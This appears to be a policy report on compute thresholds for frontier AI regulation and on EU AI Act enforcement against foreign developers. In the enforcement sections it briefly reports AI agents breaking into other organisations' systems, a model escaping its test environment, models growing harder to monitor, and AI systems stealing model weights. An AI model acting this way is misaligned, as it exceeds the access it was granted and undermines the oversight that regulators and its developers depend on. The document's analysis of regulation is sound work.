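California's SB 53 applies as soon as a company starts to train a model above the compute threshold, with no procedure for rebuttal or designation. Its main duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer that meets only the compute test must publish a lighter transparency report. According to a California Assembly (2025) committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the revenue figure at $100 million, and legislators removed models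 below the compute threshold from its coverage to meet opponents' objections. Meta's revenue is far above $500 million, but Llama 3.1 405B was trained with too little compute for the law to cover it.

Korea's two extra conditions, on cutting-edge technology and serious impact, can only reduce the number of models that the compute threshold selects. The final list will be very short, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The ministry will hold back fines for at least a year from January 2026 and will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths, according to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a briefing from the Korean law firm Shin & Kim.

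| Model | Training compute | EU | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | About 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Systemic-risk tier, unless Meta rebuts the presumption | Outside the law | Outside the duty for large models |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Basic tier, unless the Commission designates it | Outside the law | Outside the duty for large models |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Unpublished; probably above 10²⁵, unclear against 10²⁶ | Systemic-risk tier, unless OpenAI rebuts the presumption | Unclear | Unclear |

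Llama 3.1 405B falls between the European compute threshold and the higher one used by California and Korea. If Meta released it today, the company would have to notify the European Commission and meet the duties of the systemic-risk tier, but would have no obligations under California's and Korea's rules for the largest models. The choice of threshold also affects which countries seem to matter. Schwab and colleagues used California's threshold when they judged that Mistral and Cohere fell short of the frontier. With the European threshold, they might have reached a different conclusion about France and Canada.

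GPT-5 is harder to classify because OpenAI has not published its training compute. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that it probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. GPT-5 is still almost certainly above the European threshold, but the comparison with GPT-4.5 does not show whether it is above California's threshold of 10²⁶. If it is below, California's duties never applied to GPT-5, OpenAI's best model when it was released, even though they might have applied to the weaker GPT-4.5.

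### How many models the thresholds will cover

A fixed threshold covers more models every year because developers keep using more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year over the previous decade, and it projects the number of models above each threshold to 2028. It estimates that the world's AI computing will grow about fourfold a year, assumes that 30 to 40% of it will go into training models for release, and divides that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions to get a median and a 90% interval for each year.

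| Year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP by year end | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by year end | Total above 10²⁷ FLOP by year end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

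On the median figures, roughly 50 models would fall between the European and Californian thresholds at the end of 2026. The number of models on the European list would more than double between 2026 and 2028. More models would be added each year than the year before, so a regulator that hired only enough staff for this year's models would fall behind.

These projections are less certain than the intervals suggest. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every real count fell inside the interval, but they had built the method using data from 2017 to 2023, which included the test years. The count for 2024 is a better check. The method gave 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and Epoch AI had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to match the data.

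The models counted also differ from those that each law will cover. The counts include some models that will never be on sale in Europe and some that generate only images or video, which might not count as general-purpose. They omit models that are not notable in some way, because the underlying database excludes them, and models that other companies have modified enough to owe duties of their own.

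Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier. For example, a regulator could look up the largest model every three months and cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. This might appeal to a regulator because the median number of new models covered stays at 14 to 16 a year, as the last column of the table shows. The regulator could plan its work and would not have to keep amending the law.

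A moving threshold would be harder for developers to apply, since each would need to know how much compute its largest competitor had used. It would also exempt models that a fixed threshold covers. If the largest model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵, and a new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B would be exempt. Exempting such models makes sense if the main danger comes from capabilities that nobody has yet learned to defend against, but much less sense for biological weapons, because a model that can help a novice make one is just as dangerous after a better model appears.

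### Why compute is becoming a weaker guide

Developers can improve a trained model's answers by using more compute during inference, when people use the model. For example, they can let it reason for longer or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that growth in inference could undermine training thresholds altogether. His rule of thumb is that ten times more inference compute improves a model about as much as five times more training compute. By that rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither the European nor the Californian threshold would reflect this gain, because both count only training compute.

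Ord cautions that extra inference helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and that many methods stop improving after a certain point. Extra inference is also expensive, and the cost recurs with every use. But an attacker may need an exceptional answer to only one question, such as how to break into a particular network, and could concentrate spending on it. Ord also expected developers to keep finding ways to make use of more inference.

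His argument is weaker where developers use inference during training, which he treats as a separate scenario. A company might have a model work at length on difficult problems and then train the next model on its best solutions. The Commission counts the compute used to generate such data if the data are private, so this inference can still push a model over the European threshold. Thresholds mainly omit inference that takes place after the model is finished.

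Ord suggests two thresholds as a possible fix. The law would cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP of initial training, and also any model above a lower figure, such as 10²⁴, whose developer had trained it further to benefit from large amounts of inference. Under this rule, DeepSeek-V3 would be exempt, but the lower threshold would cover R1, which DeepSeek built by training V3 to reason at length.

Ord points out that the repair would make the law more complicated and its boundaries less clear. Someone would have to decide how much reasoning ability makes a model subject to the lower threshold. The rule would also cover many more models. In Kumar and Manning's data, 19 models were above 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of 2023, compared with 4 above 10²⁵. Training for long reasoning has become standard since Ord wrote, so his lower threshold would apply to most new models above 10²⁴. Ord also considered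 adding inference compute to the total, but saw a deeper problem with that. The same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, so the law would regulate uses of a model rather than the model itself.

Distillation causes a similar difficulty. A small model trained to imitate a large one acquires part of what the large one learned with a fraction of the compute, so its own training compute understates what went into it. The Commission has decided that developers need not count the compute that went into the large model. This is understandable, since counting it would classify every small model distilled from a large one as a systemic risk, including many that are harmless. But it means that compute is least informative about small models that are unusually capable for their size.

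Better algorithms also reduce the compute that a given capability requires. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the requirement falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. A capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today would require 10²⁵ in about two years at the slowest rate, or in about seven months at the fastest. With a range this wide, nobody can say with confidence how long a threshold will last. DeepSeek released V3 five months after the release of Llama 3.1 405B and reported similar or better results on most tests with less than a tenth of the compute, which is consistent with rapid progress. But this is only one comparison, and the results are DeepSeek's own.

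Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that a threshold above which governments would ban training would have to come down as algorithms improve. Kumar and Manning's projections suggest the opposite for a threshold that triggers ordinary duties, because a regulator with hundreds of models on its list will want to raise it. Both arguments are sound, but no single threshold can satisfy both. A higher threshold gives regulators a manageable number of models but misses more of the small, efficient ones, which a lower threshold would catch along with a great many models that pose no danger.

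Any compute threshold is harder to apply when developers keep their training compute secret. In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported that no model in Korea or abroad had reached 10²⁶ FLOP, but Epoch AI's estimates, which Kumar and Manning cite, had already put two models above it in April. Outsiders mostly have to infer compute from clues such as a company's chips, so it is hard to say which was right. In the European notification, developers give the Commission their compute estimate to two significant figures and the method they used. California's law does not require developers to state a model's compute in their published transparency reports, so the public may learn that a company considers a model covered but not how close other models came to the threshold.

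Better methods for distributed training, which spreads one training run across many sites, could also make large runs harder for governments to notice.

### The case for a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these weaknesses but argue that critics expect too much. They see a threshold as a first filter that is easy to apply and picks out a small group of models for closer study. Other tests are then used to assess how dangerous each model is. Kumar and Manning take this position, following earlier work by Heim and Koessler, even though they project that the number of models above a fixed threshold will grow quickly. The EU's legislators took a similar view in *Recital 111*, which describes 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial threshold, to be adjusted over time and supplemented with measures of capability.

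*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) is more critical of thresholds but reaches much the same conclusion. It treats them as necessary but not sufficient, since the main regimes attach no duty to inference. It also cites a harsher view from the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. If she is right, a threshold would be a poor filter as well as a poor final test. The evidence so far does not support that strong a conclusion. Models such as DeepSeek-V3 show that a developer can achieve more with less compute, but the best models of any given year have still come from companies with enormous computing resources.

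A compute threshold can misclassify some models and still be acceptable if regulators can correct the mistakes, but the three regimes differ considerably in their ability to do so. In the EU, a developer can argue that a covered model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that the threshold missed. Korea's extra conditions may exempt a harmless model, but the rules described by Shin & Kim contain no way to add a dangerous one below 10²⁶ FLOP. California has no way to exempt or add an individual model.

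California can adjust its coverage only by changing the definition for everyone. The Department of Technology must recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, but only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power. Requiring legislation protects companies from sudden changes, but it is slow for a field in which the compute needed for a given capability may fall by two-thirds or more within a year. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but it had not changed the number by late July 2026.

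### What other triggers would catch

Lawmakers could also select models by testing their capabilities, or base regulation on companies or uses instead of models. The table compares these options on three cases that are difficult for a compute threshold or its alternatives.

| Trigger | Small model with a dangerous capability | Ordinary model with very heavy inference | Well-funded start-up with no revenue | When the answer is known |
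|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the training run is large | Before training |
| Capability tests | Catch it if the test is good | Catch it only if testers use as much inference | Catch it | After training |
| Rules for the whole company | Catch it if a covered company made it | Catch it if a covered company runs it | Depends on how the law selects companies | Before training |
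| Revenue | Misses it unless the developer has large sales | Misses it unless the developer has large sales | Misses it | After the financial year |
| Spending on AI | Misses it unless the developer spends heavily | Misses it unless the developer spends heavily | Catches it | During or after the spending |
| Duties on inference | Catch it on a monitored service | Catch it on a monitored service | Catch it once it serves users | During use |

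Capability tests come closest to measuring what the law is meant to regulate. ITIF, the think tank that criticised Korea's revenue thresholds, also considers the country's compute threshold blunt and would prefer oversight based on how systems perform. Rules based on a good test would cover a distilled model that was dangerous for its size and exempt a large model that proved mediocre. The result would still depend on the test conditions, since giving a model a minute to work on a problem would reveal little about what it could do in a week.

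A law that used only capability tests would also have to say who must run them. Requiring every developer to test every model to find out whether the law applied would burden thousands of small companies and researchers. If only the makers of the most advanced models had to run the tests, the law would need a way to identify them in advance, and compute is the obvious choice. Capability tests are therefore more convincing as a second stage after a compute threshold than as a replacement for one. The European Commission has said that it may in future use benchmarks even for the simpler question of whether a model is general-purpose.

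The EU compares a model's capabilities with those of the best models of its time, so its standard has the same drawback as a compute threshold that moves with the frontier. A capability can drop out of the top tier without becoming any less dangerous. A fixed standard, such as whether a model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, would avoid this problem, but legislators would need to agree on a list of dangers, and the list would miss any that nobody had thought of.

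Another approach is to regulate the company rather than the individual model. The risks often depend on practices a company applies across its models, such as how it protects weights, supervises agents and decides what to release. A company-wide rule would cover a distilled model, a model that uses heavy inference and GPT-5, whatever its exact compute, and would apply even before a new model existed. California partly takes this approach, since its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers". But a company enters that group only by training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its required public framework must cover only models above that threshold.

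Company-based rules miss unexpected developers. If a company that was not on the regulator's list trained a dangerous model with little compute, no duty would apply. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law.

A company rule also needs a way to select companies. Revenue is the easiest measure to use, because companies already report it and auditors check it. It also fits one purpose of the law, to place expensive duties on companies that can pay for them. But revenue has little to do with danger. A start-up might raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before selling anything, and under SB 53 it would owe only the lighter report. The revenue figure is also a year old, so it can understate the current size of a company whose sales are growing quickly.

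A test based on spending would catch this start-up, because the money that goes into a frontier model leaves records even when the results are secret. But it is difficult to decide which costs to count, since they include chips, salaries and data, and a large technology company uses many of the same people and machines for other products. Spending also has some of the drawbacks of compute, because better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of a given capability.

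The last option is to attach duties to inference, by requiring cloud companies and model providers to identify their largest customers, watch for dangerous use or refuse certain requests. Ansari rated twenty such mechanisms and found that, for fifteen of them, a major provider already uses the underlying technology. The ratings don't measure whether a regulator could rely on that technology. He assigned them himself, and a second person who checked seven agreed exactly on five.

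Duties on inference would cover the case that worries Ord most, an unremarkable model that becomes dangerous when given enough computing power. They would also apply to very large numbers of ordinary requests, and monitoring those requests would raise more serious privacy problems than monitoring a few training runs. Ansari found no mechanism that would be adequate against a state that ran the model itself. The commercial evidence for his ratings is also of little use for assessing models that people run on their own hardware, where no provider can monitor or refuse requests.

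## Enforcing one jurisdiction's law against a foreign developer

None of the leading developers of frontier models is based in the European Union, so the EU's AI Act is the best test so far of whether a government can enforce its rules against foreign developers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The Commission can decide by itself that the Act applies to a company, but it has much more trouble finding out what happens inside a model or a laboratory unless the company answers its questions and gives it access.

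### How a foreign developer comes under the Act

The Act applies to every provider that places a GPAI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. Placing a model on the market generally means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business. The definition in SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an unofficial copy of the Act, includes supply free of charge. A Chinese developer that gives Europeans free access to its model can therefore have the same duties as an American one that charges for it.

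Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules also cover models that a company uses only in its own processes, if those processes are essential to providing a product or service to others or affect the rights of people in the EU. An American company that never sold its model could thus come under the Act by using it to run a service for European customers.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face as an example. Some legal experts disagree and think that the Act covers only models already on the market.

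The official's reading is hard to reconcile with the definition, because a break-in does not supply the model in the course of business. The Commission would have a safer argument if the model was already on sale in Europe when the incident happened. That may be true of the Hugging Face attack, since *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two models involved was OpenAI's flagship, Sol.

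The Commission needs little from the company at this stage, because it can check whether Europeans can buy, use or download a model. However, it may need the company's records to prove that the company is using a model internally.

### The authorised representative

A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. Article 54, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the representative to check that the provider has met its duties and to keep the technical documentation for ten years. The AI Office can ask the representative, instead of the provider, for whatever it needs to establish compliance. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk.

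The representative gives the regulator a local address for its letters, which solves one of the problems Portugal's consumer authority had with the foreign toy seller. Collecting money is still a problem, because Article 54 does not make the representative liable for the provider's fines, and a representative may be a small firm with few assets of its own.

The representative must also resign if it has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the Act, and tell the AI Office why. This gives the regulator a warning from someone who has seen the documents, but the regulator may lose its local contact just as a dispute becomes serious. The Commission can still write to the company's headquarters, and it can treat the failure to appoint a representative as an infringement.

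### Requests for information

The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the next steps in Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101. An investigation usually begins with a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documentation the Act already requires and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for their answers.

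The AI Office called its first letters "simple" requests, but model providers would be unwise to assume they can ignore such requests. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91 and makes no exception for simple ones. A legal briefing on Mondaq explains that the Act's separate procedure for AI systems does let a company ignore a simple request, though the company risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer.

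Businesses that build products on a model can report a suspected breach to the European Commission through the channel described in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The developer's employees can use a confidential whistleblower tool, which Fortune (2026) reported as enforcement was about to begin. A business customer might notice missing or incorrect documentation, but only someone inside the developer is likely to know that it skipped a safety test.

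The AI Office also has weaker powers over models than over products. According to Mondaq, it can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates AI systems that it alone oversees, including products that a developer builds on its own model. Articles 91 to 93 give it no similar power to enter a model provider's offices.

A regulator can use its inspection powers only on premises it has a right to enter. In December 2025 the Commission made an unannounced visit to premises in Ireland to investigate the Chinese retailer Temu under a law on foreign subsidies. According to Sorainen (2026), it has since reached the preliminary view that Temu failed to hand over information about its management, IT systems and business records. The Commission could at least send inspectors to a building in the EU, which it has no right to do in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

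### Evaluating the model

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Outside experts may carry out the evaluation.

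The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let the Commission ask for a model's source code and weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can ask for everything the company's own employees can see. It can also require the company to turn off any logging that would show what the testers did, which makes it harder for the developer to prepare the model for the questions.

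A frontier developer would probably find this the most intrusive part of the Act. It might worry that a leak would give its weights to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. To reduce that risk, the regulation sets confidentiality and security requirements for outside experts. The Commission must also consider whether an expert has had contracts with any provider in the previous year. These rules help with conflicts of interest, but the AI Office would attract spies if it held copies of frontier models.

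Without the company's cooperation, the Commission can buy ordinary access to a public model or download one with open weights. It can learn a good deal this way, including whether the safeguards are easy to get around. But it cannot examine an unreleased model or test a closed model with its safeguards removed.

Before August 2026 the Commission depended on companies to offer access to their models. In May, OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although it has no power to demand anything. Agence Europe reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said access would become mandatory where necessary from August.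 The Commission can then fine a company for refusing, but it still cannot log in to a server in the United States against the owner's wishes.

### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its basic duties. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, it can ask the provider to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The article calls these requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. A provider may also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding and then close the matter.

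The ordinary procedure could take months or years. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, the Commission needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, so they are the Commission's best chance to act before harm occurs. But the Commission would need to learn of the danger early, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

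If a developer refused to withdraw a model that it ran from servers in Virginia, the Commission could not turn the servers off. It would also have less leverage over local intermediaries than it would with a dangerous toy, because the Act's duties for importers and distributors apply only to AI systems and not to GPAI models, as Freshfields points out. Regulators could still act against European products that use the model, or use other laws. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after sexualised images made with the company's Grok tool spread on its platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

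### The maximum fine, with an illustration

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, mishandled a request for information, refused access to a model or ignored a request for corrective measures. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

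As an illustration, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025. If the Commission counted the revenue of the whole group, the maximum fine in 2026 would be:

0.03 × $403 billion ≈ $12.1 billion

A company with less than €500 million in turnover would face a maximum fine of €15 million, because 3% of its turnover would be less than that. A well-funded start-up with few sales could probably treat €15 million as a cost of doing business.

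Actual fines are likely to be much lower than the maximum because the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. That law allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, so the penalty was less than a twentieth of the maximum.

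Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. If the company challenges the fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding any pause for court proceedings. Cases can be slow in practice. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and took nearly two years to fine it €120 million.

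The Commission can fine a company without its consent, and inside the EU it can also collect the fine without consent. Under the EU treaties, national authorities must enforce the Commission's fines through their ordinary civil procedures. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have subsidiaries in Ireland and customers throughout the EU, so the Commission would have some money to pursue there, though it might have to show that particular money belonged to the company it had fined, or that a customer owed it to that company.

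### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm acts as the representative of several providers. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

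The AI Office sent one set of questions to selected developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they protect their models from theft, including theft by other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises the interview in which Virkkunen gave these details. She said that some developers received no request because they had already been in close dialogue with the Commission.

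The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq. The AI Office asked them for the summaries and for an explanation of how they comply with EU copyright law. This was a sensible place to begin, since anyone can check whether a company has published a summary. But the AI Office will learn little from the answers about whether a model can help someone attack a power grid.

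By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The recipients of its questions included Chinese companies, although the Commission had not published any names. Arab 48 says the replies concerned safety and security, whereas Mondaq and Nemko Digital both say the questions to the larger group concerned copyright and training data.

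In the autumn the AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had entered other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public in July, so its early notice came from the companies it was supposed to supervise.

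At the start of December 2026, the Commission's only publicly known formal steps were requests for information, which depend more heavily on honest answers than its other powers do. It had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a corrective measure or a fine against a model provider. It is too early to call this a failure after four months, especially as, under the Act, the Commission is expected to ask for information before it tests a model for compliance.

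The AI Office is also short of staff. Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. A Commission official gave slightly different figures to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*: 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, out of 145 in the office. The compliance team, which also has other duties, therefore has about one person for each company that received the copyright questions.

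The Commission has proposed another 38 posts. Fortune reported that this expansion was already under way, but according to Soares, the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even with all of them, the office would have fewer people for this work than the think tank Pour Demain recommends. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain called for at least 160 staff to supervise GPAI models by 2030.

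### When the company has nothing in the jurisdiction

The large American developers have too much business in Europe to ignore a fine easily. For a company with no European office, staff or bank account, the best precedent is Clearview AI, a New York company that built a facial-recognition service from billions of online photographs. Between 2022 and 2024, data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million. In response to the Dutch fine, Clearview said it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that EU law did not apply to it. It is not known to have paid any of these fines. In 2023 the French authority added €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown it was obeying the first decision.

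Clearview also contested a British fine of £7.5 million. A tribunal annulled it in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law-enforcement and security bodies, which the tribunal held were beyond the reach of British data-protection law. A higher tribunal overturned that ruling in October 2025. Britain may therefore have jurisdiction to prescribe rules for Clearview, but it would still have to find assets to seize if the company refused to pay.

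A government in this position would normally have to ask a court in the company's home country for help, and the court would probably refuse. American courts often enforce foreign judgments in private disputes, such as an order to pay damages for a broken contract, but generally not public penalties. In 1825 Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." In 1892 the Supreme Court said the test is whether a law punishes an offence against the public or gives a private person a remedy. A fine from the Commission looks much more like punishment for a public offence. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also excludes fines and other penalties from its statute on the recognition of foreign money judgments.

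There are good reasons for the rule against enforcing foreign penalties. A court that collected the fine would be using its own state's power to carry out another government's policy. It would have to either accept any foreign penalty, however unjust, or decide which foreign laws deserved respect, which could cause diplomatic trouble. The rule also protects people from punishment at home under laws made by governments they cannot vote for. But it lets a company cause harm abroad and protect its money by keeping it at home. States can agree by treaty to collect each other's fines, as EU members do in some cases, but the EU has no such treaty covering the AI Act with the United States or China.

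Governments can still restrict a company's access to their market. Four cases show how much the result depends on what the company wants there.

| Case | What the authority did | What the company had at stake | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | The data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data | A growing market, though it had no EU office yet | OpenAI blocked Italian users, made privacy changes and returned after about four weeks |
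| X in Brazil, 2024 | The Supreme Court blocked the platform and froze money belonging to X and to Starlink, another of Elon Musk's businesses | A large market and an affiliate's local assets | X appointed a representative, paid its fines and returned after more than five weeks |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | The data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | Many users but no Italian office | DeepSeek denied that EU law applied; its app disappeared from Italian app stores |
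| 4chan in Britain, 2025 | Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the forum £20,000 for ignoring a request for information | No British office or significant assets | 4chan refused to pay and sued Ofcom in an American court |

OpenAI changed its service in 2023 because it wanted Italian customers back. Italy's data protection authority did not fine it until December 2024, when it imposed a €15 million penalty that OpenAI challenged. The changes were modest and included clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. An order to retrain a model or delay it by six months would have cost much more, and OpenAI might have stayed out of Italy for longer.

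The order against DeepSeek achieved less. Italians could no longer get the app from the main stores, but anyone could still download the company's open-weight models from elsewhere. People can also get around a website block by using a virtual private network to appear to be in another country. These gaps matter more for cyberattacks, where one determined user may be enough to cause harm, than for data protection, where reducing the number of users reduces the harm.

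Regulators can also act against the company's local customers. In 2021 Sweden's data-protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview, and the Dutch authority later warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could expect large fines if they used it. Regulators can enforce the law more easily against a European bank than against a foreign AI laboratory, and most banks would quickly stop using a model if their regulator told them to.

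British law lets Ofcom ask a court to make payment companies, advertisers and internet providers withdraw their services from a website. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act contain no equivalent for GPAI models. Such measures also harm local businesses that have built their products around the model. If thousands of European companies depended on one developer, a threat by the Commission to exclude that developer would be hard to believe.

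### American objections and the case for using the powers early

The US government has objected to European digital fines for reasons that have little to do with AI safety. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum calling foreign fines and digital taxes on American companies extortion and threatening tariffs in response. After the Commission fined X in December 2025, the US trade representative threatened to restrict European service companies, naming SAP, Spotify and Mistral AI among the possible targets. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had overseen the EU's digital laws, from entering the United States. When the Commission announced its Google fine in July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports.

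The administration mainly complains that European digital laws single out successful American companies and take their money. The EU answers that its rules apply to every company that does business in its market. The first requests under the AI Act support the EU's position, since companies in Europe and Asia received them too. But the Act's heaviest duties will still apply mostly to American developers. Although this does not make the law discriminatory, it means nearly every major case will also be a dispute with Washington.

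American pressure does not change the Commission's legal powers, but a fine on one AI company could lead to tariffs on European carmakers or restrictions on European software firms. To avoid this, the Commission might choose smaller fines, wait longer or settle for commitments. It would be hard to prove that American pressure was the cause in any particular case, since the Commission also has ordinary legal reasons for caution.

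Shortly before the powers took effect, a group of researchers and civil-society organisations urged the Commission in a letter to use them "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime's credibility depended on imposing penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

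A regulator has good reason to do more than ask questions, because companies decide how much to spend on compliance partly by watching what happens to those that fall short. If it only asks questions, they will learn that polite answers are enough. But a hurried fine could also damage the regime. Several important parts of the Act are untested, including its application to models that escape from testing, and a defeat in the Court of Justice would encourage other companies to resist.

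A second open letter, which Uuk describes, asked EU leaders in November to follow up the information requests with the Commission's other powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories, who included the AI researcher Stuart Russell, pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. An evaluation under Article 92 would be a good next step, because it would produce evidence that does not depend on the company's word and would be less provocative than a fine. If a developer refused access, the Commission would also have a much simpler case, since it would only have to prove the refusal, not that the model was dangerous.

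## Whether a large market's rules change the model sold everywhere

European law may affect what a laboratory in San Francisco builds, even though the European Commission cannot search it. If a company has to change its product to sell it in Europe, and a separate European version would cost more than changing the product for everyone, the company will probably follow the European rule worldwide. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). A Columbia Law School article about her work, also titled *The Brussels Effect*, explains that the rules spread through the market, so other countries need not sign a treaty or face sanctions.

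Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies apply a European rule everywhere, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had both effects. Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide, and it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil. Few governments have copied the AI Act so far. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found two Peruvian laws that echo it and similar drafts in Canada and Brazil. A developer could change its model for everyone even if no other government copied the Act.

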